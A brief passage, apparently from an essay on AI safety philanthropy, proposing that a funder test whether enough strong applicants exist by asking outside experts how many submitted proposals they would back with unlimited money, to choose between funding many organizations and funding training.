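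The number of good applicants is also the easiest assumption to check. A funder could call for AI safety proposals with money already set aside for two or three awards, then ask outside experts how many of the proposals they would back if money were unlimited. Ten organizations would look feasible if the experts chose fifteen proposals, but if they chose only two, the funder would do better to spend its money on training.
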